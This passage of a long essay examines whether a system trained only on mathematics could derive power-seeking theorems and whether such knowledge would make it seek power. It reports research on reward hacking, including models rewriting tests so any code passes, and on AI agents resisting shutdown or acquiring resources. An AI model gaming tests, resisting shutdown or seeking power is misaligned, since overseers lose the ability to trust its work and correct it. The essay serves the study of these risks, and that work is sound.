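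This is closer to Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems about resources than to the theorems about options, because the wheat planner would build machines even if the decision to grow wheat were already final.

### When fewer options are better

The two lemmas hold everything fixed except the choice itself. Relying on them can lead to bad decisions when having an option changes what other people do, as Thomas Schelling stressed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

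Suppose an army defending a town has a bridge behind it. If the enemy attacks, the army loses 2 by retreating over the bridge and 5 by fighting. If there is no attack, it gains 3. The enemy gains 2 if it attacks and the army retreats, loses 4 if the army fights, and gets nothing by staying away. With the bridge in place, the enemy expects a retreat and attacks, so the army loses 2. If the army burns the bridge where the enemy can see it, the enemy expects a fight and stays away, so the army gains 3. The first lemma remains true, because once an attack begins, an army with a bridge does better than one without, but the lemma leaves out how the enemy reacts to the bridge.

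Options can also be tempting. Someone who is trying to stop smoking may prefer a house without cigarettes, which breaks Kreps's rule that a set of options is at least as good as any of its parts. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer published a theory of such preferences in 2001.

Choosing can also take effort, so a larger set of options can be worse, but only if the extra options are hard to ignore. Suppose the value of each option is a random number between 0 and 1, and each inspection subtracts 0.04 from what the chooser ends up with. The best of four options is worth 0.8 on average, which leaves 0.64 after four inspections. Someone who had to inspect twenty would keep only 0.15, less than the 0.46 from inspecting just one. But someone who can stop after four still keeps 0.64 on average, even if sixteen more options are available.

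Commitment is probably the most important exception for arguments about power, since powerful agents usually have to deal with others. People might give more resources to a machine they can switch off than to one that can resist them. In that case, a machine seeking resources would have a reason to leave its off switch alone, at least while it needed those people.

### How separate were the discoveries?

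Counting names would overstate how often people found the idea independently. Torsell reports that Hosiasson spent the academic year 1929/30 in Cambridge and read another of Ramsey's unpublished papers, probably during that visit. She thanked Ramsey in a footnote, although she had already been thinking along similar lines. There is no record that she saw his note on the value of knowledge. Ramsey was responding to John Maynard Keynes, who had also worked in Cambridge. Good acknowledged two earlier books that contained parts of his argument. Savage's proof, however, appears to have been independent.

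The economists' work also overlapped, although Traeger says that the environmental and financial ideas of option value developed independently until Dixit and Pindyck's book. Ben Bernanke had already extended the environmental idea to the timing of business investment in 1983, and Kenneth Arrow had written about irreversible investment before his paper with Fisher. Shannon and Slater quantified a belief that chess players already held. Turner and colleagues cite both turnpike theory and empowerment, so their theorems aren't an independent rediscovery of either.

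The shortness of the proofs is better evidence that the idea is easy, since anyone who writes down a maximum and an average has nearly everything the second lemma needs. Yet able people missed it. In 1921 Keynes asked why more evidence should make a probability a better guide to action, and called the question "highly perplexing". Good remarked that seventeen distinguished philosophers of science had overlooked the connection with rational choice at the 1957 conference where Ayer spoke. They knew more than enough mathematics but were thinking about what probability statements mean. The proof becomes short once someone treats the problem as a choice between acts with different payoffs.

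All these people also had experience of making choices. Henry considered a road and a forest, Hosiasson wrote about a photographer deciding whether to travel when it might rain, and Shannon wanted a machine to win at chess. Their examples suggest that the idea is easy to discover for someone who already has goals and is deciding what to do, but they are much weaker evidence about a system that has never had to choose anything.

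## Could a system that knows only mathematics find these results by itself?

The word "derive" can mean three things. It can mean that a theorem follows from the axioms a system starts with, as these theorems certainly do. It can mean that a system can prove a theorem when given its statement, and the best systems of late 2026 almost certainly could prove these. It can also mean that a system arrives at a theorem nobody has stated or asked for. There is much less evidence about whether systems can do this, and most of it comes from systems that know far more than mathematics.

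### What follows from the axioms

Because the theorems need only the ordinary axioms of mathematics, even a very simple program could in principle find their proofs. It would generate every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and check whether each one is a valid proof. It would eventually find a proof of every theorem that has one.

In practice, a program that searched through every possible proof would take far too long to find these results. Suppose the shortest proof of a theorem takes 1,000 symbols from an alphabet of 50. There are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of that length, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even with unlimited time, the program would just add the theorem to a list of all the other truths it had found, with nothing to mark it as worth reading.

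### Proving a theorem on request

The proofs use very common mathematics. The swap argument uses a basic rule for comparing finite sets by pairing off their members. The economists' lemmas about larger sets and about averages are just as familiar, and the one about averages is a special case of Jensen's inequality, a standard theorem.

Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean, contains versions of all three facts. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A mathematics-only system trained on Mathlib would therefore already have been trained on these facts, under names unrelated to choice.

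Mathlib had more than 270,000 theorems in May 2026, according to *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), a set of slides by the language's chief architect. He compares proving a theorem in Lean to playing a game. The player sees a goal and some facts, and makes moves that transform the goal until nothing is left to prove. A small program called the kernel then checks the finished proof. A system can practise this game without reading ordinary prose, because the kernel's check shows whether it has won.

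Researchers have also formalised much of the theory of Markov decision processes. *CertRL* (2020) defines these processes and their policies in Coq, another proof language, and proves that a method called value iteration finds the best policy. The method starts with a guess at the value of each state, then repeatedly recalculates each value from the values of the states one step away.

Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, proved a harder result in Lean about Q-learning, in which an agent estimates from experience how good each action is in each state. Under suitable conditions, the estimates converge with probability 1, even if the agent learns from one long run in which each state depends on the last. The proof needs much more theory about random sequences, whereas the swap argument needs only finite sets and a comparison of numbers. Zhang's accompanying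 code, *RL Theory in Lean*, includes the basics of finite decision processes and mirrors Mathlib's structure so that parts of it can move there. Stating Turner and colleagues' theorems in Lean would still require defining orbits and POWER, but much of the rest could build on existing code.

Provers can now handle much harder statements. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI began to release that month, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. An internal version of Astra had already produced the results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, each of which solved or made substantial progress on a long-standing open problem. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes the company's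 estimate that finding all ten solutions cost about $2,000 in computation.

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, which is fewer than one family for every ten problems. OpenAI didn't publish the prompts, but it told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until other people can use the model.

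Some of the proofs were wrong, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* attributes the withdrawals to a sign error. It also reports that OpenAI revised fourteen other manuscripts and that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. Sutherland expects most of the rest to be correct or repairable. Such errors matter less for a theorem about options, because a short Lean proof would settle whether a system had proved it.

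The Riemann hypothesis, the problem that Minsky gave his imaginary machine, now has a proof too. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on it with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says that he steered the project towards a promising approach and that Claude made advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

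Claude and OpenAI's models were trained on huge amounts of ordinary text as well as mathematics. That text almost certainly included decision theory and may well have included the power-seeking theorems. A system trained without it would also miss mathematicians' informal explanations, and would probably be a weaker prover. But an argument that pairs up reward functions is far easier than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so even a much weaker prover should manage it.

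### Who asks the question?

People usually choose the problems that a theorem prover works on. OpenAI chose the problems for its evaluation, and Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures project, which is listed on Lean's timeline, catalogues open conjectures in a form that provers can attempt. A system without such a list has to choose which results to look for.

Nearly all mathematical truths are dull. Joining a true statement, such as 2 + 2 = 4, to any other statement with "or" produces a true statement, even if the other one is false. There is therefore at least one worthless truth for every statement that anyone could make.

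The same problem arises in decision theory. Consider maps with five places and two roads out of each, where every road leads to one of the five places. There are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, such maps. For each map and starting place, a system could count how many orderings of the rewards make each road the better choice. It could fill a table with tens of millions of correct counts without ever producing the general rule that the road with more options is better under most orderings when its options contain a copy of the other road's.

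The system would also need a reason to make the table. Researchers who study decision processes usually fix a reward function and look for the best policy. Turner and colleagues fixed the options and varied the reward function, because they wanted to know what machines with unknown goals would do. A system that doesn't know about machines with goals wouldn't have that reason, but it might vary the reward function anyway, because mathematicians often learn something by varying what they had kept fixed.

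Programs have been generating conjectures since the 1970s. Douglas Lenat's 1976 program AM started with about a hundred simple concepts, mostly about sets, and some 250 rules of thumb for creating new concepts and scoring how interesting they were. It arrived at numbers, then primes, and then the conjecture that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way. AM proved nothing, and Lenat had written the rules that scored its ideas. He and John Seely Brown later attributed much of its success to the programming language Lisp, in which a small change to a mathematical definition often produced another meaningful definition.

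In the late 1990s, Simon Colton's program HR came up with a known mathematical concept without being asked to look for it. The concept was the set of whole numbers that are divisible by the number of divisors they have. For example, 8 has four divisors and is divisible by 4. Colton thought the concept was new, but two mathematicians had already defined it in 1990.

Siemion Fajtlowicz's Graffiti, a 1980s program, used data instead. It stored a collection of networks, calculated various quantities for each one, and proposed inequalities between the quantities. It kept an inequality only if it held for every stored network and gave a tighter bound on at least one of them than all the inequalities it had already kept. Mathematicians later proved or refuted many of its conjectures. If a program like this were given the table of counts and a measure of which sets of options contain copies of which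 others, it would probably soon propose something close to the majority theorem, though whoever chose those quantities would have done most of the creative work.

Minimo, described in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia et al., 2024), is probably the nearest thing to a mathematics-only system that chooses its own questions. It starts with a set of axioms and an untrained neural network. The network proposes statements and tries to prove them, and training favours statements that it can prove only with difficulty. As the network improves, its statements become harder. Poesia and colleagues ran Minimo on propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory, and found that it also became better at proving theorems that people had written. Dong and Ma (2025) used a similar method to train a language model in Lean, with one part of the system proposing statements that the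 other part could barely prove.

A system that selects for difficulty would probably pass over the lemma about larger sets, because it would prove the lemma early and easily and then get no further reward for proposing it. The majority theorem is harder, but stating it requires first defining a process, a policy, the value of a policy, and an orbit. If that takes twenty choices and the system makes each one correctly one time in ten, it would write the theorem once in 10²⁰ attempts. Training can greatly improve those odds, but only if the intermediate definitions also earn reward.

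Selecting theorems for usefulness gives a different outcome. A system that collected lemmas to help with other proofs would keep the lemma about larger sets, which mathematicians use constantly. It would have little reason to keep the majority theorem, which helps to prove very little else.

Systems also find results while looking for something else. Anthropic describes a new result about the Riemann zeta function that Claude reached as an "unintended byproduct" of a request to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Claude offered to write up the findings and recommended that a human number theorist check them. However, the request had already led Claude to the right area of mathematics.

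OpenAI's model may have gone further by posing some of its own questions. Several mathematicians suggested this to *Scientific American*, saying they doubted anyone at the company had thought of some questions in the October manuscripts, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not answer the magazine's inquiry about this. If the mathematicians are right, machines can already choose research questions well, though this model could have learned what counts as a good question from the human writing in its training data.

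The answer probably depends on which problems the system works on. A system that knows only mathematics might well derive the majority theorem as a by-product of studying games, shortest paths or control problems, but it would be unlikely to do so while working on prime numbers.

### Vectors and permutations

If a system did print the theorem, the case of the woman at the street corner, with three places to end up, would read roughly as follows. Across the six orderings of any three numbers, the larger of the last two exceeds the first at least as often as the first exceeds both.

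This theorem also implies that if three runners are split into a team of two and a team of one, and nobody knows anything about them, the winner is more likely to come from the team of two. It applies equally to the heights of trees and the prices of houses. Nothing in the formula favours interpreting it as a result about someone keeping their options open.

"Shutdown" is also an interpretation of the mathematics. In the model it is a state that leads only to itself, which mathematicians call an absorbing state. An absorbing state can also represent a gambler who has lost all his money or a genetic variant that every member of a population now carries. The café and the library on the woman's map are absorbing states too, though neither represents being shut down. Similarly, POWER is a rescaled average of the largest values of some sums. Turner and colleagues had to argue that it matches what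 people mean by power, using examples from ordinary life.

Even within mathematics, it is hard to connect a formula to what people mean by it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, written before anyone had verified the proof, explains that Lean can confirm that an argument proves the claim at the top of a file, but not that the claim is the Riemann Hypothesis. To address this, the Lean and Mathlib communities used a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted, and checked with two independent programs that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement.

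Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI's formal proof in Lean for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, does not match the accompanying paper. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found the mismatch. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

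In both cases, people were comparing one piece of mathematics with another. To connect an absorbing state with a machine's off switch, a system needs information about machines, which a mathematics-only system lacks by definition. Suggestive names add little of this information. Zhang's files contain the words "decision" and "reward", but a system that saw those words only inside formulas could learn that a reward is a number attached to a state, not that anyone would want one. Prose explanations in the training data would supply some of the missing information, which is one reason it matters how well people can filter such data.

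### Recovering what was left out

A fair test has to use a system that was never trained on the theorems, because an ordinary language model asked to derive them may reproduce them from its training data. In October 2025, the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems from a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that these solutions had already been published, but the list's editor didn't know about them.

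The best-known experiments on withheld knowledge are in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), by Treutlein and colleagues. They gave a city a code name and trained a language model on statements of its distance from other cities, without naming the city. The trained model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it, without writing out any reasoning. Other models learned that a coin was biased from the results of individual flips, or what a function did from pairs of inputs and outputs. The method was unreliable, especially with smaller models and complicated patterns.

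In these experiments, the model already knew about Paris and biased coins and had to work out which familiar idea fitted the evidence. Later work by Balesni, Korbak and Evans, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2025), suggests that this prior knowledge matters a great deal. They taught models pairs of invented facts in separate documents, such as who a person's spouse is and where that spouse was born. Without writing out the steps, the models could not combine two invented facts, but they could often combine one invented fact with one they already knew. They could combine two invented facts when they wrote out the steps.

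A mathematics-only system would have an advantage over the model in the city experiment, because every missing theorem about decisions follows from the axioms it still has, whereas the capital of France cannot be derived from algebra. But it would have to construct the concept of a policy, while the model only had to recognise Paris.

Training language models only on old texts comes closer to testing whether a system can construct something new. In late 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich presented Ranke-4B, a family of such models whose training texts end at dates between 1913 and 1946. They built the models mainly so that historians could study how people of the time wrote and thought. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can produce general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Even if it succeeded,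 such a model would still have read about clocks, falling bodies and people making decisions.

### Testing it directly

Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment that withheld decision theory from a capable system and tested whether the system would rediscover it. Such an experiment could be built from existing parts. The experimenters would train a prover on formal mathematics that includes probability, linear algebra and the theory of permutations, but not decision processes, games or economics. They would replace every name in the files with a meaningless label, so that the system couldn't take hints from words such as "reward".

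They would then test the prover with different amounts of help. In one version, it would get the majority theorem and have to prove it. In another, it would get only the definition of a decision process and have to propose general facts about it. In the hardest, it would get only a fixed amount of computing time and have to choose its own questions.

To score the last two versions, the experimenters have to fix the target beforehand, because anyone who reads through a million conjectures looking for one about power will probably find something that fits. A program could then try to prove the target from each conjecture in a few steps, and count each proof as a success. The limit on steps is essential because the target is a theorem, so a long enough proof can reach it without using the conjecture. The experimenters should also record how highly the system ranked the conjecture, since a success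 in its top hundred is much stronger evidence than one in place 600,000.

The experiment would also need a comparison. The experimenters could withhold a second subject of similar difficulty, such as the theory of error-correcting codes, and see how often the system recovered each. If it recovered both equally often, it would be good at mathematics but have no particular tendency to find theorems about power.

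A cheaper experiment could use the models trained on old texts. The training texts for a model with a 1913 cut-off don't include Keynes's question about the value of more evidence, or the answers that followed. The experimenters would have to remove Peirce's earlier discussion from those texts before asking the model Keynes's question. They could word it first as a question about evidence and then as a choice between two bets, to see whether the second wording makes the proof easier to find, as it seems to have done for people. The Zurich models have only four billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, which is few by current standards, so a failure would be weak evidence until someone trained and tested a much larger model.

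## Does knowing that power is useful make a system want it?

Suppose one of these experiments worked, and a system trained only on mathematics proposed the majority theorem and proved it. The system would have a true belief, at least in a minimal sense, about which actions serve most goals. Whether it would act differently depends on whether a belief about means can motivate an agent that has no goal for those means to serve, which is an old question in philosophy.

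### Means without ends

The philosopher David Hume held that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Someone who learns that the last train to Leeds leaves at 23:10 will hurry to the station only if she wants to be in Leeds. On this view, a system that learns the majority theorem will likewise seek power only if it already wants something that power would help it get.

A stronger view, once common, is that acting rationally consists only of choosing suitable means to one's ends. Writers often attribute this view to Hume also, as Sylvan notes in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* explains that the view worries moral philosophers because an agent would not be irrational to refuse to behave morally if moral behaviour did not serve its ends. By the same reasoning, an agent would not be irrational to ignore power if power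 did not serve its ends.

Many philosophers think that rationality itself requires people to take the means to their ends. Suppose a woman intends to run a marathon in May, believes that she must start training now, and has no intention of starting. On this view she is being irrational, whether or not she has good reason to run the marathon. Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality*, treat many such cases as failures of a person's mental states to fit together, like believing that you are a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that you have overcooked the eggs.

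This seems to give beliefs about means some force of their own, but on the "wide-scope" reading, the requirement only forbids a combination:

intending E, believing that E requires intending M, and not intending M.

The encyclopedia's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways out. The runner can start training, give up the marathon, or stop believing that she needs to train. Critics object that the requirement treats these as equally good, although dropping a belief because it is inconvenient hardly seems rational. But we need some way out other than taking the means, because the means to an end may be wicked or crazy, as Way (2012) observes in *Rationality, instrumental*. In any case, an agent that doesn't intend E meets the requirement without doing anything. The majority theorem can't establish that an agent intends E, because it shows only that many different ends would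 favour the same M.

Christine Korsgaard argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that nothing requires us to take the means to our ends unless some principle directs us to adopt those ends. If she is right, a fully rational system would need principles for choosing its ends, and a theorem about what serves most ends is not such a principle.

Prudence is probably the best case for the view that a belief can move an agent by itself. Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that people who know they will have a reason to want something later have a reason to prepare for it now, even if they have no present desire to. An agent that expected to receive an unknown goal tomorrow might therefore use the majority theorem to decide to keep its options open today. A Humean would reply that the agent will prepare only if it already cares about its future goals. On either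 view, though, the agent must believe that it will have goals, and a mathematics-only system has no data from which to form that belief.

Learning a fact can also seem to change a desire directly. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx describes wanting a doughnut, reading that it contains 600 calories, and wanting it less. A Humean would say that the person already wanted to stay healthy. De Font Reaulx treats desires as more like estimates of some basic value, so new information can correct them. This gives inference a larger role than Hume did, but it still requires a basic value to estimate.

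### Achilles and the tortoise

Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) gives another reason to doubt that accepting the theorem would be enough to make a system want power. Achilles offers the premises that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other (A) and that two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing (B). It follows that the two sides are equal to each other (Z). The tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, so Achilles asks it to accept a further premise, that if A and B are true, Z must be true (C). The tortoise accepts C but still doesn't accept Z, so Achilles has to add that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The exchange continues in this way, and months later Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps.

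The tortoise has all the premises it needs, but it won't draw the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Winch took this to show that learning to infer means learning to *do* something. Similarly, a proof checker can apply a rule only because its code carries the rule out. If programmers deleted a rule from the code and stored it in the library as a statement, the checker could verify fewer proofs.

If "take the means to your ends" were only a line in a system's library, it would likewise have no effect on what the system does, and neither would the majority theorem. But a checker can also follow a rule perfectly without having any statement of it, so a system could reliably keep its options open without having the concept of an option.

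### Theory without the habit, and the habit without theory

Neuropsychologists look for "double dissociations", in which one patient has lost one ability and kept another, while a second patient shows the reverse. Such a pair suggests that neither ability depends on the other. Similarly, one system can know that power is useful without pursuing it, and another can pursue power without knowing that it is useful.

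An economist can prove that extra money never makes a consumer worse off, since she can still afford everything she could afford before. She may still turn down a job at a bank because she likes teaching. This is consistent with her proof, which, in Thorstad's terms, is about what would help her, not what she will pursue. She presumably wants some money, so a printed copy of her proof is a clearer example, because it contains the whole argument but has no tendency to do anything.

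Several well-known game-playing systems are examples of the reverse. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents in 54 simulated environments, many of them Atari games, without using the games' scores. The agents earned reward when they failed to predict what would happen next, so they tended to look for the unfamiliar. They had no penalty for dying and no signal that a game was over, but in many games they learned to stay alive because dying sent them back to the start, which they could already predict well. If dying had led to a surprising new screen, the same training would have encouraged it.

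The hide-and-seek agents in OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker and colleagues, 2019) learned to control resources. Hiders earned reward when no seeker could see them, seekers earned reward when they could see a hider, and no agent earned reward for touching objects. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. After the seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps, the hiders began to take the ramps away or lock them in place before the seekers could move.

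AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself. It was given the rules, and its only reward was the result of each game, with nothing extra for keeping its queen or having more legal moves. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2021) analysed its network and found that it came to value pieces at close to the rates in chess manuals, and that mobility and king safety began to matter later in training.

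These systems learned from experience what worked in one setting. The hiders' habit of moving ramps would be useless in chess. A general theorem applies to any environment that meets its conditions, so theory could help a system extend a disposition to new situations, though these agents acquired theirs without it.

### What reward does to a network

The game-playing agents all learned from reward, and it is tempting to conclude that reward is what they wanted. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that this conclusion doesn't follow. His argument is mainly about policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly so that actions that earned reward become more likely. In the simplest version, each adjustment is

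change in θ = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, R is the reward, and α sets the size of the steps. π(a | s) is the probability the network gave the action it took, and ∇ log π is the direction in which to move θ to raise that probability.

For example, suppose a program at the street corner has a single adjustable number, θ, and turns right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). It starts with θ = 0, so it turns right half the time. If it turns right and receives a reward of 1, then with α = 1 the formula adds 0.5 to θ, and the probability of turning right rises to 62%. A reward of 2 would have raised the probability to 73%, and a reward of 0 would have left θ unchanged. The reward affects only the size of the adjustment, and the program never has to observe the reward or want it.

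Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever processing led to the tidying, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later learn that the button strengthens its habits, but that gives it no reason to press the button itself, because nothing in its training has made it care about stronger habits. If it cares about tidying, it has a reason not to press the button, since doing so might make it care about the button instead.

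The usual reply is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce systems that seek reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for leaving descendants, but people mostly care about other things. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that goes with it. If an agent gets a reward only by reaching a red door, training favours going to red things as strongly as it favours seeking reward.

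This argument doesn't rule out power-seeking. In a footnote to the essay, Quintin Pope says the robot would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values. That would be an instrumental goal, and the robot could have it without caring about reward.

Critics of the essay replied that an agent with a sophisticated understanding of the world would often get more reward by working out what will be rewarded than by simply doing the task. Training should therefore push it towards doing so, they argued, even if it didn't at first. Language models, for example, learned to represent what words mean, although they started without any such representations. Turner answered that an agent can influence which experiences it learns from, and may avoid those that would change its goals. This seems plausible for an agent that understands its own training, but a simple agent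 couldn't protect its goals this way.

Another objection concerns planners such as AlphaZero, which searches through possible continuations before it moves. The longer it searches, the more its choice depends on which moves actually win rather than on learned habits. Such programs will give up pieces to make a win more certain. Turner replied that AlphaZero is still not trying to increase the reward signal itself. The disagreement is partly about words. AlphaZero's search does aim at winning, which is what the reward measured, but nothing suggests that it would choose a falsified score over an actual win.

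Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay, agreed that it isn't true by definition that trained systems pursue reward. But he later added that he considers various kinds of reward-seeking very likely, and cited a language model that cheated on tests of its code. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* (2023) accepts a narrower version of Turner's claim, that a trained policy need not act to maximise its reward function. As its title implies, the researchers who train the policy do aim for high reward.

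In December 2025, Turner withdrew one of his arguments. He had reasoned that an agent early in training has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. But language models have read about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, so he now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. A mathematics-only system hasn't read about reward, which makes it closer to the agent he originally had in mind.

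### How a rare habit could spread

*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a toy model to examine when training would favor explicit thinking about reward over ordinary skill. In a simplified version, suppose a system thinks about the grader in one attempt out of 1,000 and succeeds in 90% of those attempts, compared with 60% of the others. If each round of training multiplies the frequency of each approach by its success rate, the odds of thinking about the grader grow by half every round, and it becomes the more common approach after 18 rounds. But the ordinary approach also improves with practice. If its success rate reaches 90% after five rounds, thinking about the grader loses its advantage while it still occurs in less than 1% of attempts.

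Varied training can favor a general habit of thinking about the grader, because that habit can gain from every kind of task, while ordinary skills may have to develop separately for each. In the model, such a habit can win out even if it starts out rarer, provided the training is diverse enough. According to a footnote, much of this analysis could also apply to instrumental power-seeking, if it helps on enough of the training tasks. Nobody has tested the model on real systems, and by the post's own account several of its assumptions are unrealistic. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* similarly finds that what a system learns can depend on which strategies it tries first.

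### Four routes from knowledge to disposition

Knowing that power is useful can most directly lead a system to seek it if the system has a planner that consults its beliefs. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), a post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, defines a motivation as a pattern that favours actions it believes will lead to some result X. A system motivated to collect coins would start collecting keys once it learned that keys open chests full of coins. As in Hume's account of motivation, the new belief works through a motivation the system already had. A mathematics-only prover may have a planner of this kind, with finished proofs as its X, but it would use the majority theorem only as a lemma in proofs about orbits or permutations. To use the theorem to guide its own actions, it would need beliefs that connect "states" and "actions"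 with its own situation.

Training could also reward a system for using the theorem. If citing it led to accepted proofs, the system would learn to cite it more often, but this is a disposition to write a certain line in a proof, not to seek power. If engineers instead trained the system to solve thousands of Markov decision processes, rewarding it for the best action in each, it would learn to choose actions that keep options open whenever the given reward function favours them. A system trained only on mathematics could learn this, because the training data need not mention the outside world. The habit would at first apply only to written exercises, but it could matter a great deal if someone later used the system's answers to control a machine.

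A system that can change its own goals or code could give itself a desire for power, but it would need a reason to do so, and a system with no ends has none. A system that already has ends could seek power to achieve them without adding a new desire. Reflection might still change its motives in less predictable ways, and *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* concedes that the model leaves this out. Most provers can't edit themselves, but some, such as Minimo, learn from proofs of statements they proposed, so they change themselves through their choice of problems. This process doesn't favour power unless power somehow helps the system find suitable proofs.

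Finally, a system could imitate agents described in its training data. A language model that has read many stories about machines resisting shutdown might continue a new story the same way, and might act similarly when given real tools. It would not need any prior wants, or any understanding of why resisting shutdown is useful. A system trained only on mathematics has read no such stories. The nearest thing in its data is the formal definition of an optimal policy. The system could imitate that by writing down more optimal policies, but the definition contains no AI character for it to play.

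## Has training on text about misbehaviour been shown to change behaviour?

Researchers have directly tested whether language models imitate misbehaviour they read about, by training them on text about badly behaved AI systems and measuring what they do afterwards. The text often changes behaviour, at least for a while, but the reason is harder to identify. A model may have learned a useful fact, such as a loophole in a test, or it may be playing a character the text described. In other experiments, researchers reward the misbehaviour itself during training. A theorem about power is more like a fact than a character or a reward, so the evidence about learning facts matters most for a mathematics-only system.

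### Documents that only describe cheating

Hu, Wright and colleagues came closest to testing whether knowing about a behaviour makes a model more inclined to do it, in their 2025 Anthropic report *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They studied reward hacking, or earning reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. For example, a model asked to write working code might instead rewrite the test so that any code passes.

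Hu and colleagues used a language model to write two sets of documents. One set said Claude cheated for reward whenever it could, and the other said it never did. Neither set contained an example of cheating. Both used words about reward and hacking about equally often, so vocabulary alone couldn't explain a difference in the results. The researchers trained several models on about 150 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the first set or 92 million of the second. They then gave the models tasks with an incentive to cheat, such as writing a glowing review of a phone from its specifications.

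| Model | Measure | No documents | "Always cheats" | "Never cheats" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XL | Cheating | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| XL | Reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku | Cheating | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Haiku | Reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

These were the most capable models in the experiment. Among the less capable models, the first set didn't increase cheating in one, and the second set didn't reduce it in another.

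The worst effects didn't last through realistic further training, of the kind that turns a model into a helpful assistant. In coding tasks, the Haiku model trained on the first set tried to overwrite the test 0.09% of the time, compared with 0.02% without the documents, and the further training brought this to about zero. Milder effects, such as agreeing with a user's politics, sometimes survived. In a side experiment, models trained on the first set and then on helpful answers rarely reasoned about reward. When a later round of training rewarded cheating, all the models cheated more, but those trained on the first set reasoned about reward much more often than the others, which suggests the documents had a lasting effect that ordinary tests didn't detect.

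The first set described Claude as a cheat, but it also stated that Anthropic's training tasks had loopholes and that cheating was the most efficient way to get reward. The claim about efficiency is about the means to a goal, like the majority theorem. The experiment can't show which of these claims changed the models, because no model was trained on the claim about efficiency without the description of Claude.

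Two other experiments suggest when learning a fact might be enough to change behaviour. *Taken out of context* (2023) found that models did not act on descriptions of chatbots in their training data unless the data included many paraphrases of each description, so a theorem that appears once in a library would probably have little effect. In *Social Priors* (2026), the training documents described a model's users instead of the model, and this alone changed how much the model trusted and cooperated with people. Here facts do seem to have changed behaviour, though the model presumably already had some tendency to treat trustworthy and untrustworthy people differently.

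### Stories about AI systems

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch so that they could control all the training text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens. For some models, about 1% of the text was invented articles, stories and lectures in which an AI system faces a choice and takes either a harmful or an acceptable action. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions in thousands of similar situations. The harmful action always had some instrumental appeal, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown.

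| Training text | Harmful choices, situations used in the stories | Harmful choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus stories of harmful AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

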